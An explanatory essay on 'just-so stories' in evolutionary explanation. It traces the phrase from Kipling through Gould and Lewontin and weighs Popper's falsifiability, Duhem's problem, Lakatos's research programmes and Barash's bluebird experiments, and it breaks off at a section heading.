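# Just-so stories: explanations that fit any outcome, and how to recognise them

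## What a just-so story is

A just-so story is an explanation of how something came to be that people accept because it sounds right, although it has passed no test it could have failed. Critics use the term mostly for evolutionary explanations of bodies and behaviour, but it applies just as well to explanations of customs, institutions and social trends. The name comes from Rudyard Kipling's *Just So Stories* (1902), a children's book of made-up stories about how animals got their features.

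In Kipling's *How the Camel got his Hump*, the world is new, the animals are beginning to work for Man, and the Camel stays in the desert because he does not want to work. The Horse, the Dog and the Ox each ask him to join them, and he answers "Humph!" They complain to the Djinn in charge of All Deserts. When the Camel says "Humph!" to the Djinn as well, his back puffs up into a hump. The Djinn tells him he can now live on the hump and work for three days without eating, to make up for the three days he has missed.

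The tale accounts for the hump, and it is even close to right about what the hump is for, since camels do live off the fat in their humps when food is short. But nothing else follows from it. Camels and deserts would look the same whether the tale were true or false, and if camels had grown horns instead, the same quarrel with the Djinn could have explained the horns.

The Kipling Society's *How the Camel got his Hump*, a set of notes on the tale, cites an older explanation, a Muslim legend that Kipling's father had printed in 1891. In the legend, the camel looked like a horse until it carried a holy man's body into the wilderness, where the Angel Gabriel gave it a hump. The hump is a reward for piety in the legend and a punishment for idleness in Kipling's tale, and every camel fits both explanations.

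### How the phrase entered science

Kipling's "just so" referred to how his daughter Effie wanted her bedtime stories told, in exactly the same words each night. *Bergmann's rule is a "just-so" story of human body size* quotes his explanation. The phrase later became a scientific insult, which many writers credit to Stephen Jay Gould, the Harvard palaeontologist and essayist. An essay in the Boston Review says Gould invented it.

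Others had used the comparison before him, and Glenn Branch collected earlier uses in *Just-So Stories*, from the National Center for Science Education, an American body that defends the teaching of evolution. In 1918 the science writer Lancelot Hogben applied it to Lamarck, the French naturalist associated with the idea that offspring inherit changes their parents acquire in life. The comparison was fair, since Kipling's animals change in just that way. In one story, a crocodile stretches a young elephant's nose, and all elephants have trunks ever after. In 1935 the anthropologist Earnest Hooton complained in *Science* that anatomists had made the tarsier, a small primate with enormous eyes, the hero of "a sort of scientific Just So story".

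Between those two dates, a critic used the phrase against an explanation of social institutions. In *Totem and Taboo* (1912–13), Sigmund Freud had proposed that religion, morality and social organisation began when a band of brothers killed the father who ruled their horde. *Freud and evolutionary anthropology's first just‐so story* (Smith, 2016) treats this hypothesis as the first just-so story in that field. Freud reported in 1921, in a passage that *Freud Resources* reproduces, that an English critic had called it a "Just-So Story". He took this in good part and replied that a hypothesis deserves credit if it brings coherence to more and more new regions. This defence is weaker than it looks, because a sufficiently loose story can bring coherence to almost anything.

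Gould made the phrase famous. He used it in 1977 in "The Return of Hopeful Monsters", an essay that, according to Corliss (1978), looked for the source of large evolutionary changes in the genes that control embryonic development. A year later, in *New Scientist*, he used it to criticise sociobiology, the study of social behaviour as a product of natural selection. He wrote that evolutionists reconstructing the history of a trait "also tell just-so stories – and the agent is natural selection". Many later discussions quote the sentence, including *A hundred and two just-so stories* (Bachaud, Murphy and Johns, 2025).

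*The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm* (Gould and Lewontin, 1979) contains neither the phrase "just-so story" nor Kipling's name, although scholars more often cite it as the phrase's source. It attacked biologists for accepting explanations on plausibility alone. Olson and Arroyo-Santos (2015), in *How to Study Adaptation (and Why to Do It That Way)*, list six authors who make this mistake and add that Gould made it himself. The confusion may have begun with a section of the 1979 paper headed "Telling Stories".

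The underlying dispute is about adaptationism, the practice of explaining traits first, or mainly, by natural selection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Adaptationism* traces the dispute back to the nineteenth century.

### Natural selection and the giraffe's neck

Natural selection occurs when individuals differ in some trait, their offspring tend to inherit the difference, and some versions of the trait lead to more offspring than others. Biologists can check all three conditions in a living population. Olson and Arroyo-Santos describe a 2003 study of jewelweed, a plant whose flowers carry nectar in a tubular spur. The spurs varied from almost straight to completely curled. The researchers self-fertilised plants and found that a parent's spur curvature predicted its offspring's. Hummingbirds spent longer at the more curled flowers and carried away more pollen. These results are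 good evidence that selection can act on the spurs today, but they do not show how the spurs first came about.

An adaptation is a trait that spread because it helped its bearers survive or reproduce. One example is the malaria resistance of people who carry one copy of the sickle-cell gene.

In the familiar story, the giraffe's long neck is an adaptation for feeding. Ancestral giraffes had short necks, some a little longer than others. The longer-necked ones reached more leaves and had more offspring, so over many generations necks grew long. Like the jewelweed study, this explanation relies on variation, inheritance and an advantage, but nobody observed any of them in the ancestral giraffes. Gould called it the "canonical just-so story" because people repeat it so often.

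One of the two faults critics find in just-so stories is circularity. For example, someone might say that giraffes have long necks because selection favoured long necks in their ancestors, and offer as evidence only that giraffes have long necks and sometimes eat from tall trees today. The problem is that the effect is the only evidence for the cause. Inferring a cause from its effect is not itself a mistake, since doctors do it with symptoms. Olson and Arroyo-Santos put "circularity" in quotation marks throughout, because they think that even the best evolutionary explanations take something about unseen ancestors on trust. If they are right, some circularity is not enough to reject an explanation, which should be judged by how much independent evidence supports it.

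The other fault is that rival stories multiply. Perhaps males with longer necks won more fights over females, and females have long necks only because the two sexes develop alike. *The Exercise–Affect–Adherence Pathway*, a paper on why people give up exercise, adds that a long neck might have helped giraffes to spot predators. Each account fits the neck, so the neck cannot decide between them. Philosophers call such hypotheses underdetermined by the data. (Biologists have since looked to fossils and to feeding giraffes for evidence that would separate them.)

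The same two faults appear in explanations of other species besides giraffes. Some desert flowers smell of rotting flesh, perhaps to attract flies where bees are scarce, or perhaps to repel grazing animals. Botanists have explained the peeling bark of tropical trees as a way to let light reach living tissue, to shed the plants that grow on it, and to signal to animals that disperse fruit. Olson and Arroyo-Santos cite a review with six competing explanations for the armour plates of the stickleback, a small fish. In all these cases, both faults arise because the storyteller knows little beyond the existence of the trait.

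### Traits that are not for anything

Nearly all the rival explanations so far have been about usefulness, but a trait can also be a by-product, meaning that it exists as a consequence of other traits and selection never favoured it for itself. *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience* uses the claim that heart sounds exist to warn an animal against overexertion as an example of a just-so story. The by-product explanation is that the heart is a pump with valves, and such a pump makes a noise. Gould and Lewontin called by-products spandrels, after the tapering spaces left over where rounded arches meet under a dome. An artist may decorate a spandrel, but the builders did not put up the arches to make room for the picture.

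Genetic drift is a random change in how common a gene variant is. Suppose a variant makes up 10 per cent of the copies of a gene in a mainland population, and ten animals, carrying twenty copies between them, reach an island. If the ten are a random draw, the probability that none carries the variant is $0.9^{20}$, or about 12 per cent. In that case, the island population would lack the variant by chance, whether or not it was useful.

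Chance can also eliminate a useful variant. Gould and Lewontin note that a new mutation with an advantage of size $s$ has a probability of only about $2s$ of ever becoming established. With an advantage of 1 per cent, roughly 98 in 100 such mutations disappear. So it is risky to assume that a trait must have evolved because it would have been helpful. *Splendor and misery of adaptation* observes that adaptationists first ask what any structure is for. That question may have no answer if the structure is a by-product or a result of drift.

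### What a test involves

When the Victorian philosopher Herbert Spencer had his fingerprints taken at Francis Galton's laboratory, he reasoned that the openings of the sweat glands are delicate and that the ridges on either side protect them. Galton told the anecdote in his memoirs, and Gould and Lewontin repeat it. Spencer's explanation is a hypothesis, a proposed cause of something observed.

A prediction states what people will find if a hypothesis is true. Spencer's hypothesis predicts that the gland openings on the fingers lie in the valleys between the ridges. Galton replied that the arguments "were beautiful and deserved to be true", but that the openings run along the crests. A prediction need not concern the future. Spencer's concerned the existing position of the glands, which he had not checked.

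Spencer could have kept his hypothesis by dropping an auxiliary assumption, a further assumption without which the hypothesis yields no prediction. To get from "the ridges protect the openings" to "the openings lie in the valleys", he had to assume that a ridge shelters only what lies below it.

Sometimes such a repair is correct, so a failed prediction seldom settles a dispute on its own. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, when a model of the best possible trait does not match the data, committed adaptationists replace it with another built on the same principle, whereas their opponents may count the mismatch as evidence against selection. But the repairs can continue without end. *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience* points out that an apparent defect is often easy to explain as the best compromise between competing goals.

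### Disagreement over the term

The phrase "just-so story" is widely used but has no settled definition. Hubálek (2020), in *A Brief (Hi)Story of Just-So Stories in Evolutionary Science*, surveyed its use and found two main strategies, one negative and one positive, which exclude each other. He argues that neither captures what Gould and Lewontin meant, which was a criticism of particular methods of historical inquiry. In his view, evolutionary thinkers can either return to that meaning or concede that a just-so story is merely an "implausible narrative explanation". The second option nearly reverses the original complaint, since Gould worried about stories that were all too plausible.

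Olson and Arroyo-Santos distinguish just-so stories from accepted explanations by the amount of direct evidence. *Getting clear on just-so stories* (2023), a thesis from Radboud University in the Netherlands, instead proposes that a just-so story is an abductive inference (reasoning from a fact to a hypothesis that would explain it) that lacks independent evidence for its assumptions. Good explanations of the deep past also go beyond their evidence, so that cannot be what distinguishes a just-so story. The thesis's definition seems to fit the giraffe better, since measuring another thousand necks would add evidence without helping to show whether long necks evolved for reaching leaves or for fighting.

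Bachaud and colleagues object to the amount-of-evidence criterion on practical grounds: they say it is unclear how much evidence is enough, or how to weigh one kind against another. They needed a workable rule because they were classifying evolutionary claims made on antifeminist men's forums, 102 of which they classed as just-so stories. Their rule counts an explanation of behaviour as a just-so story if nobody has tested its predictions rigorously enough to warrant publication in a scientific outlet. A hypothesis that researchers tested, published and later abandoned is therefore not a just-so story. The rule is easy to apply, but it relies on the judgement of journal editors, and even a poor test would exempt an explanation if it were published.

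Branch would prefer scientists to think twice before using the phrase "just-so story", because Kipling, unlike scientists, was writing fantasy. If a hypothesis lacks evidence, critics can say that instead.

Behind the quarrel over the word is a disagreement about what exactly has gone wrong when someone accepts such an explanation. There are four main views:

1. A just-so story is one that no possible observation could refute.
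2. The fault lies in accepting a story because it is plausible, even if someone could test it.
3. A just-so story is a hypothesis that nobody has tested yet, and researchers can test it as they test others, though *Why isn't everyone an evolutionary psychologist?* concedes that this is often difficult.
4. Explanations differ by degree in how much they rule out, and no sharp line separates the just-so stories from the rest.

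## First view: a just-so story is one that no observation could refute

On this view, a just-so story is flawed because no possible observation would count against it. Gould and Lewontin used the idea in 1979, when they wrote that they would object less to adaptationism if its use in a particular case "could lead in principle to its rejection for want of evidence". Costello, Sedlacek and colleagues, in *Evolutionary Psychology Hypotheses Are Testable and Falsifiable* (2026), regard this as the most pointed part of the critique.

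The complaint rests on falsifiability, which the Viennese philosopher Karl Popper proposed as the mark of a scientific theory. In *Science*, the opening chapter of *Conjectures and Refutations*, Popper (1962) describes how he arrived at it as a student in 1919. His friends admired Marx's theory of history, Freud's psychoanalysis and the psychology of Alfred Adler, who traced behaviour to feelings of inferiority. The theories appealed to them because they seemed to explain everything, which Popper came to see as the theories' flaw.

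### What a theory rules out

Popper's contrasting case was Einstein's theory of gravitation. It implied that the sun bends passing starlight, so that a star close to the sun in the sky should look slightly out of place. Such stars are visible only during an eclipse. Astronomers can photograph them then, photograph the same stars at night, and compare the distances. Arthur Eddington's expedition did this in 1919 and found the shift. If there had been definitely no shift, Einstein's theory would have been false. (Popper admits in a footnote that about half the shift also follows from older physics, if light consists of particles that fall as stones do. So what separated Einstein from his predecessors was the size of the shift and not merely its presence.)

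Popper concluded that a good theory forbids certain things from happening, and that "the more a theory forbids, the better it is". For example, "It will rain before noon" gives some information about the weather, if it is true, because it rules out a dry morning, whereas "It will rain tomorrow or it won't" gives none because it rules out nothing.

The logic behind this is lopsided. Let $H$ be a hypothesis and $P$ a prediction that follows from it. If $P$ turns out to be false, then $H$ is false:

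$$H \to P, \quad \neg P \quad \therefore \quad \neg H$$

But if $P$ turns out to be true, nothing follows about $H$. If a Djinn gave the camel its hump, then camels have humps. Camels do have humps, but this doesn't prove that a Djinn gave them, because the legend about the Angel Gabriel also implies humps. Seeing more camels with humps would not change this. Costello and colleagues recall that Popper illustrated the point with the statement that all swans are white. No number of white swans can prove it, since the next swan may be different, but one black swan is enough to refute it.

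Popper still counts a successful prediction in a theory's favour if it was risky, meaning that someone who had never heard of the theory would have expected something else. People who merely look for confirmations find them nearly everywhere, and he thought that those should not count.

### The man who drowns a child and the man who saves one

Popper worked for a time with children in Adler's guidance clinics. He once described to Adler a case that he thought did not fit Adler's theory, and Adler explained it at once by inferiority feelings, without having seen the child. When Popper asked how he could be so sure, Adler cited his "thousandfold experience". Popper replied that this experience was now presumably thousand-and-one-fold. He suspected that Adler had also interpreted each earlier case using the theory and then counted it as evidence for the theory.

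Popper illustrates the problem with two men. One pushes a child into the water to drown it, and the other gives his life trying to save the child. In Freud's terms, the first man suffers from repression (he has pushed a forbidden wish out of his conscious mind), while the second has achieved sublimation (he has turned such a wish to a worthy purpose). In Adler's terms, both men feel inferior. The first needs to prove to himself that he dares to commit a crime, and the second that he dares to attempt the rescue. Popper could interpret every human behaviour he could think of using either theory.

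The example is persuasive because Freud's theory gives no way to tell in advance which outcome to expect. Covering opposite outcomes is not itself a fault, since some people do drown children and others do rescue them, and any adequate theory of behaviour has to allow for both. The theory of gravity likewise allows for falling stones and rising balloons, but a physicist who knows an object's density can say beforehand whether it will rise or fall. Freud's theory would have had the same advantage if an analyst could have told, before either man reached the water, which of them was repressed and which had sublimated.

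Popper writes in a footnote that real support requires people to agree beforehand on which observations would refute the theory, and he asks whether analysts had ever discussed such criteria. He suspects that concepts like ambivalence, the holding of opposite feelings towards the same thing, would make agreement hard to reach. The challenge is fair, but it doesn't prove that no criteria were possible. The example of the two men shows most clearly that the explanations offered *after* the event were at no risk of being refuted.

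Popper thought that much of what Freud and Adler said was important and might one day belong to a testable psychology, since nearly all scientific theories began as myths. His example is evolution by trial and error, which the ancient Greek philosopher Empedocles imagined. So on this view, calling an explanation a just-so story means that it has no evidence behind it, not that it is false.

### Two conditions

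Popper called a theory non-scientific if no *conceivable* event could refute it. This wording leaves a gap for stories about the past, which may be refutable in principle but not in practice. Kipling's tale of the camel is refutable in Popper's sense, because a witness in the desert at the time could have seen whether a Djinn was involved, but no such witness is available.

Costello and colleagues close the gap. Costello and his co-authors, most of them at the University of Texas at Austin, set two conditions for a hypothesis to be falsifiable:

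1. Its predictions are explicit and concrete enough for evidence that people could feasibly collect to contradict them.
2. Its predictions follow from it, so that it cannot still be true if they fail.

They apply these conditions to the loosest version of an old hypothesis, that species change because organisms pass on traits acquired during their lifetimes. Suppose a breeder docks the tails of some mice. The hypothesis makes a concrete prediction, that their pups will have short tails, but the pups have full tails. A defender can reply that only changes arising inside the body pass on, so a cut tail was never a fair test. The hypothesis survives its failed prediction and so does not meet the second condition.

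The second version is that traits changed by *external influences* pass to offspring. The defender can't give the same reply here, because a knife is an external influence. The pups' tails contradict the hypothesis, so it meets both conditions.

In the third version, the traits are those that an organism acquires *intentionally*. This sounds as precise as the second version, but Costello and colleagues argue that it is no more falsifiable than the first, because nobody could establish that no organism passes on an acquired trait. They conclude that precision is necessary but not sufficient.

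The lesson is right, but their third example is weaker than they suggest, because its force depends on whether the claim concerns *all* such traits or only *some*. A parent who has learned Latin and a child who has not are enough to refute the claim that parents pass on everything they intentionally acquire, but no number of such children would refute the claim that parents pass on some of it. The second version has the same weakness, since the docked mice would not refute the claim that some externally caused changes are heritable. Evolutionary explanations of behaviour usually describe tendencies and allow exceptions from the start, so a critic should ask how many exceptions would be too many.

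The first condition also makes falsifiability depend on what people are able to find out, so a hypothesis labelled "unfalsifiable" can later become falsifiable. For example, a hypothesis about the ancestry of two species might have been untestable in 1900 but routine to test once biologists could read DNA. This seems an acceptable drawback.

### What Popper said about Darwinism, and what he took back

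In his autobiography, *Unended Quest*, Popper argued that natural selection did not meet his criterion. He wrote that Darwinism is "not a testable scientific theory, but a metaphysical research programme", by which he meant a possible framework for testable theories.

Popper had two main arguments. In the first, he imagined finding life on Mars that consisted of exactly three species of bacteria. Darwinists would not accept this as a refutation, even though their theory might seem to predict a rich variety of forms. They would say that, of all the mutants that had arisen, only these three were well enough adjusted to survive, and they would say the same if there were one species or none. So the theory does not really predict variety, and Popper thought it could not explain it either.

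The second argument is about the word "adaptation". If biologists call a species well adapted because it survives, then "the well adapted survive" just means "the survivors survive". Popper called this "almost tautological". A tautology is a statement that is true whatever the facts are, such as "all tables are tables". Dolbeault (2024), in *Is Darwinism a Metaphysical Research Program?*, points out that biologists can avoid this problem by measuring adaptation independently of survival, but adds that this is very difficult. It is not always so difficult, since the botanists who studied jewelweed did it by measuring how much pollen hummingbirds carried away.

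Popper did not mean "metaphysical" as an insult. He called the theory invaluable and said it guided research, for example into how bacteria adapt to penicillin. He also thought it better to admit ignorance than to explain adaptation by God, because the appeal to God looked like a final answer. Creationists still quoted him. In *Popper and Evolution*, Brush mentions a bill proposed in Maryland in 1982 to give creationism equal time in schools. The bill declared that neither evolution nor creation could be "logically falsified".

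By then Popper had changed his mind about "the testability and logical status of the theory of natural selection", as he wrote in a 1978 article. Critical Rationalism's *Karl Popper on the scientific status of Darwin’s theory of evolution* (2010) reproduces the passage. He withdrew only his claim that natural selection is untestable and close to a tautology. He mentioned industrial melanism, the spread of dark moths in sooty districts, as a case in which people can watch selection happen. He did not withdraw his description of Darwinism as a research programme, and he repeated that really severe tests of natural selection are hard to find. His doubts had been about the mechanism of evolution, not common descent. He wrote that the theory that all life on Earth descends from a few simple organisms had been well tested.

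Commentators disagree about how much Popper changed his view. Brush says that he "reversed himself", while Dolbeault argues that he mostly changed the definition of natural selection. Popper's 1978 article considers natural selection in a narrow sense that leaves out sexual selection, the spread of traits that help in winning mates. The theory in this sense is testable, but it is false as a complete account of evolution because it cannot explain the peacock's tail. Biologists today use a broader sense that includes sexual selection, and Dolbeault holds that Popper still thought this version hardly testable. Dolbeault's account fits the details better, but it plays down the fact that Popper spoke of a recantation.

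The episode matters less for just-so stories than its fame suggests, because Popper was judging a general theory. Critics who say "just-so story" usually mean a particular explanation, such as the one about the giraffe's neck. A hypothesis about one trait in one species may be easy to refute, even if no discovery on Mars could refute natural selection. Likewise, evidence for natural selection in general doesn't show that giraffes evolved long necks to reach leaves.

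### Duhem's problem

The main objection to falsifiability as a test of single hypotheses comes from the French physicist Pierre Duhem, who argued that in physics a prediction never follows from a hypothesis alone. The reasoning so far depends on the assumption that it does.

In *Physical Theory and Experiment*, Duhem discusses an experiment that many physicists regarded as decisive. Newton had held that light consists of tiny projectiles, and his system implied that light travels faster in water than in air. Léon Foucault measured the speeds and found that light travels more slowly in water. This did not prove that light isn't made of projectiles, because the prediction also depended on assumptions about how matter attracts and repels them, and those assumptions could have been wrong. Duhem thought that physicists could have built a projectile theory that agreed with Foucault's result if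 they had considered it worth the effort. His caution looks wise now, because in 1905 Einstein proposed that light does come in particles of a kind, although they do not travel faster in water.

With the auxiliary assumptions written in as $A_1$ to $A_n$, the argument becomes:

$$(H \land A_1 \land \dots \land A_n) \to P, \quad \neg P \quad \therefore \quad \neg(H \land A_1 \land \dots \land A_n)$$

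At least one item in the brackets is false, but we can't deduce which. Duhem compares the physicist to a doctor, who must diagnose a patient from the symptoms of the whole body, rather than to a watchmaker, who can take a watch apart and examine each wheel. Ivanova, a philosopher at Cambridge, explains that Duhem thought no rule could settle whether to give up the hypothesis or an assumption, and that scientists would in the end rely on intuition.

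The American philosopher W. V. Quine later extended the point beyond physics, arguing that people can hold on to any statement if they are willing to change enough of their other beliefs. Philosophers often speak of a single "Duhem–Quine thesis", although Gillies, in *Philosophy of Science in the Twentieth Century*, treats the two claims as separate. Duhem's more modest claim is enough to raise a problem for the first view.

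Explanations of how traits arose depend on many auxiliary assumptions. For example, one desert flower smells of rotting flesh, supposedly to attract flies. If a botanist watches the flowers for a month and sees no flies, a defender of this story can say that it was a poor year for flies, or that the species that once pollinated the flower has died out. Either reply might be true. But a defender who always has another reply can protect any story, including one that met both of Costello and colleagues' conditions when it was first proposed. Whether a story can be refuted therefore depends partly on how its defenders behave.

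Popper acknowledges that such a rescue is always possible, but says it destroys or at least lowers the theory's scientific status. His example is Marxism. Its early predictions about the coming revolution were testable, he says, and when they failed, Marx's followers reinterpreted both the theory and the evidence to make them agree. Some corrections to a theory are honest, but Popper does not say in that lecture how to tell them from such rescues.

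### Good and bad repairs

In the nineteenth century, astronomers found that Uranus was straying from the path that Newton's theory required. They kept the theory and questioned their assumption that they knew of all the planets. They calculated where an unknown planet would have to be, and in 1846 found Neptune close to that spot. When Mercury strayed as well, they tried the same repair and looked for a planet nearer the sun. There was none, and explaining Mercury's orbit required Einstein's theory.

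The philosopher Imre Lakatos built his reply to Duhem's problem around repairs of this kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) calls the result a radical revision of Popper's criterion. In his radio talk *Science and Pseudoscience* (1973), Lakatos objects that Popper ignored how stubborn scientists are. They do not drop a theory just because a fact contradicts it. He adds that if Popper had asked a Newtonian what would make him give up his theory, the Newtonian would have been as much at a loss as a Marxist.

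So Lakatos judges a series of theories, which he calls a research programme, instead of a single theory. A programme has a hard core, which its supporters refuse to give up (for Newtonians, the three laws of motion and the law of gravitation), and a protective belt of auxiliary assumptions, which they change when predictions fail. A programme is progressive if it predicts new facts and some of these predictions succeed. It is degenerating if its supporters only make changes to fit facts they already know. *Science as Successful Prediction* gives his 1970 version of the rule for accepting a new theory, which must have "corroborated excess empirical content" over the one before it. This means that the new theory must imply something the old one did not, and observation must support it.

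An ad hoc rescue is a change that saves a hypothesis from a failed prediction without yielding a new one. The proposal that Neptune existed was not ad hoc, since it implied that a planet would be found in a particular part of the sky. The proposal of a planet inside Mercury's orbit was not ad hoc either, since it also implied where astronomers should look, but they found no planet there.

Lakatos's favourite example of a successful prediction is the return of Halley's comet. Edmond Halley used Newton's theory to predict it, and the comet came back after both men were dead. Lakatos says that Halley calculated the return to the minute. Halley was far less exact than that, but his prediction was still a striking success at a time when many people took comets for divine warnings. Lakatos contrasts this with Marxism, which predicted that the working class would grow poorer and that the first socialist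 revolution would take place in the most industrial society. When workers grew richer and the revolution came in Russia, Marxists explained both facts afterwards.

Costello and colleagues say that evolutionary psychology, the study of the mind as a product of natural selection, follows Lakatos's approach. Their example of a repair begins in 1990, when researchers proposed that people could undermine a romantic rival in any context by spreading rumours that the rival was promiscuous. Later work found that such rumours harm a woman's chances with men who want a long-term partner, but may improve them with men who want a brief affair.

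The revised hypothesis fits both rumours that harm and rumours that help, as Adler's theory fitted both the murderer and the rescuer. It is better than Adler's because it predicts which effect will occur and when, so a study could contradict it. Costello and colleagues also praise the revision for having "resolved the apparent anomaly", but by Lakatos's standard that doesn't count in its favour, because any patch resolves the anomaly it was made for. By that standard, the revision is progress only if the distinction between long-term and short-term partners has since led to successful predictions about something other than the rumours that prompted it.

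Lakatos's standard also has a weakness. It is good at exposing a bad record, but it sets no deadline for abandoning a programme. Lakatos says that a programme may need decades to become progressive, and that sticking to a degenerating one is not dishonest as long as its record is public. So a storyteller whose last five repairs led to nothing new may still hope that the sixth will.

### Stories that are refutable and still poor

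Under the first view, too many hypotheses seem to count as just-so stories, because a determined defender can make almost any hypothesis irrefutable (Duhem's problem). A second objection is that the view also excludes too many real just-so stories.

Herbert Spencer's explanation of fingerprints passes Popper's test, since Galton was able to refute it. It was still a poor explanation, because Spencer had settled on it without looking at a finger. The idea that tropical trees peel to shed the plants growing on them is also easy to test, by counting whether trees with peeling bark carry fewer such plants than their neighbours. Even so, someone who believes it without thinking to count believes a just-so story in the ordinary sense of the phrase.

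"All swans are white" is as falsifiable as a statement can be, but Lakatos denies that testing such statements one by one amounts to science.

This limits what defenders of evolutionary psychology can gain by proving that their hypotheses are falsifiable. A critic could accept that every hypothesis in the field is falsifiable and still complain that people believe some of them before anyone has tried to falsify them. Costello and colleagues show convincingly that several are falsifiable, by citing ones that researchers tested and refuted. They are also worried by a survey in which 111 academics rated, on a five-point scale, whether the field's theories are unfalsifiable. The average answer was 2.89, just below the midpoint, which looks more like indecision than the fairly prevalent belief that Costello and colleagues see in it.

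## Second view: the fault is accepting a story because it is plausible

On the second view, whether an explanation is a just-so story depends on why people accept it. This view comes mainly from a 1979 paper by Gould and Lewontin, who thought that evolutionary biologists were making Spencer's mistake on a large scale by believing explanations simply because they made sense.

"Panglossian" in the paper's title refers to Dr Pangloss, the tutor in Voltaire's *Candide*, who believes that everything is for the best and that noses exist to carry spectacles. Gould and the geneticist Richard Lewontin thought biologists reasoned like Pangloss when they looked at a part of an animal, came up with a use for it, and concluded that the part existed for that use.

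### The spandrels of San Marco

The central dome of St Mark's in Venice rests on four round arches, with four triangular spandrels between them. Each spandrel contains a mosaic in which an evangelist sits at the top and a man representing a biblical river pours water into the narrow part below. Gould and Lewontin say that the spaces came first, because a dome on round arches leaves them whatever anyone plans to put there, and that the artists then made use of them. But the pictures fit so well that a visitor might suppose the builders made the triangles for them.

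The example is meant to separate a trait's current use from the reason it exists. Gould and Lewontin add that even if blushing turned out to be an adaptation, this would not help explain why blood is red.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett, in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995), objects that the triangles were not inevitable. Something has to fill the corner between a dome and its arches, but the builders could have used squinches, small arches set across the corners, which had been familiar in Byzantine architecture since about the seventh century. The smooth triangles gave a better surface for mosaics, which the Venetians built the church largely to display. The mosaics therefore help to explain the triangles, which Dennett calls adaptations.

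Dennett seems to be right about the church, which weakens Gould and Lewontin's example. The biologists he asked had assumed that geometry made the triangles necessary. They had accepted this claim about origin because it sounded right, even though it came from a paper that warned against doing so. But the distinction between use and origin doesn't depend on the church. Blood, for example, is red because of the chemistry of haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen, whether or not blushing is useful.

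### How to find a purpose for everything

In what Gould and Lewontin call the adaptationist programme, biologists divide an organism into traits, then explain each trait as the best design for some function. The division can mislead. The shape of the human chin, for example, depends on how two regions of the growing lower jaw interact. Selection may never have acted on the chin as such, though it seems to need a purpose because it looks like a separate part.

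If a part then turns out to be poorly designed, biologists say that it is a compromise that contributes to the best possible whole. Pangloss defends his venereal disease in the same way, arguing that Europe would have no chocolate if Columbus had not caught the disease in the West Indies. Gould and Lewontin acknowledge that compromises between parts are real, but object that biologists seldom consider any other reason for an imperfection.

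They list four common styles of argument:

1. If one adaptive explanation fails, try another. Biologists once thought that the zigzag edges of some clam shells strengthened the shell. Later they explained them as sieves that keep out large particles.
2. If one adaptive explanation fails, assume that another exists. Two researchers, Costa and Bisol, hoped to find that genetic variation in deep-sea animals went with the stability of the environment. They found no such link, and concluded that animals of different groups had different adaptive strategies.
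3. If there is no good adaptive explanation to begin with, blame ignorance of how the organism lives. Alfred Russel Wallace, who discovered natural selection independently of Darwin, argued in 1899 that the details of a land snail's shape and colour could depend on differences in plants, insects, sun and wind that people would think trivial.
4. Concentrate on present use. A label beside a model Tyrannosaurus at Boston's Museum of Science called the tiny front legs a puzzle and suggested that they may have helped the animal to get up.

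Gould and Lewontin accept that Tyrannosaurus used its front legs for something. But its ancestors had longer ones, and finding a use for the short legs doesn't explain why they shrank. Gould and Lewontin suggest that the front legs shrank as a side effect of the head and hind legs becoming larger. Researchers could test this by studying how the proportions of the body change with size.

The first style is harmless if someone tests the new explanation, and Gould and Lewontin say the newer explanations they mention "may all be right". The second and third are worse, because nobody has proposed anything specific enough to test. Costa and Bisol, for example, did not say what the different strategies were, at least in the passage Gould and Lewontin quote.

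Gould and Lewontin complain that when an adaptive explanation fails, biologists usually replace it with another instead of suspecting that the trait is a by-product or a result of chance. They also object that biologists often treat consistency with natural selection as sufficient proof, when "plausible stories can always be told". Suppose five explanations fit a trait equally well and exactly one is true. Someone who picks one with nothing else to go on has a four in five chance of being wrong, however convincing it sounds.

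### The bluebird experiments

Gould and Lewontin's main example is a 1976 study of mountain bluebirds by David Barash, who wanted to know how a male reacts to signs that his mate has been unfaithful. Barash mounted a stuffed male near the nests of two pairs while the resident male was away looking for food. When the male returned, Barash counted his aggressive approaches to the model and to the female. He did this three times at each nest, ten days apart, once before the female laid her eggs and twice afterwards, for a total of six presentations.

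On the first visit, the males were very aggressive towards the model and less, but still substantially, aggressive towards their mates. Aggression towards the model fell on each later visit, and aggression towards their mates dropped almost to zero.

Barash explained this by the risk of raising another male's young. Before the eggs are laid, an intruder may still father the chicks, so the resident male benefits from driving him off. The resident may even benefit from driving off the female and finding another, if other females are available. The risk ends once she has laid. Barash concluded that the results were "consistent with the expectations of evolutionary theory".

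Gould and Lewontin agree that they were. But the males might simply have got used to the model. A male who has already attacked a stuffed bird and found that it does nothing has little reason to attack it again ten days later, or to bother his mate about it. This is habituation, and it would produce the same decline even if eggs made no difference. The two explanations come apart only for a male who sees the model for the first time after the eggs are laid:

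| Explanation | First sight of the model, before laying | Second sight, after laying | First sight, after laying |
|---|---|---|---|
| The male guards against raising another male's young | Strong attack | Weak attack | Weak attack |
| The male learns that the model is harmless | Strong attack | Weak attack | Strong attack |

Barash's design covered the first two situations but not the third. Gould and Lewontin suggested adding the third as a control, which would have required only some fresh nests. An intermediate result could have meant that both explanations were partly right. Habituation was also only a plausible story at this stage, but Gould and Lewontin offered it as something to test.

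Morton and colleagues repeated the experiment in 1978 with eastern bluebirds, a closely related species, and added a stuffed female. They hoped to confirm Barash's conclusion but could not. No male approached his mate aggressively after inspecting the model at any stage of nesting. The females attacked the female model more than the males attacked the male one, and one female flew off with the female model's head.

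Morton and colleagues then suggested that spare females might be scarce among eastern bluebirds and common among mountain bluebirds. If so, a male mountain bluebird could drive away a mate he suspected and find another, whereas a male eastern bluebird would have to put up with her. They concluded that both studies fit evolutionary theory, as they presumed "any careful study would". Gould and Lewontin asked what good a theory is if it cannot fail in a careful study.

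The new explanation is better than they make it sound. Barash had already said that his explanation assumed a supply of replacement females, so Morton and colleagues were not inventing an excuse. They could also have tested their suggestion, which predicts that a male who loses his mate finds another sooner among mountain bluebirds than among eastern ones. Because they had studied a different species, their result could not show that Barash was wrong about his. Their mistake was to treat the agreement with evolutionary theory as a result, when they had only just thought of the species difference that produced that agreement.

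Repeating Barash's design with more mountain bluebirds would not have settled the matter either. Testing forty males would address the worry that his two were unusual, but not the worry about habituation. If all forty met the model before laying and again afterwards, the results could fit both explanations as well as Barash's did. The missing control requires males who first meet the model after laying.

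### Three charges in one

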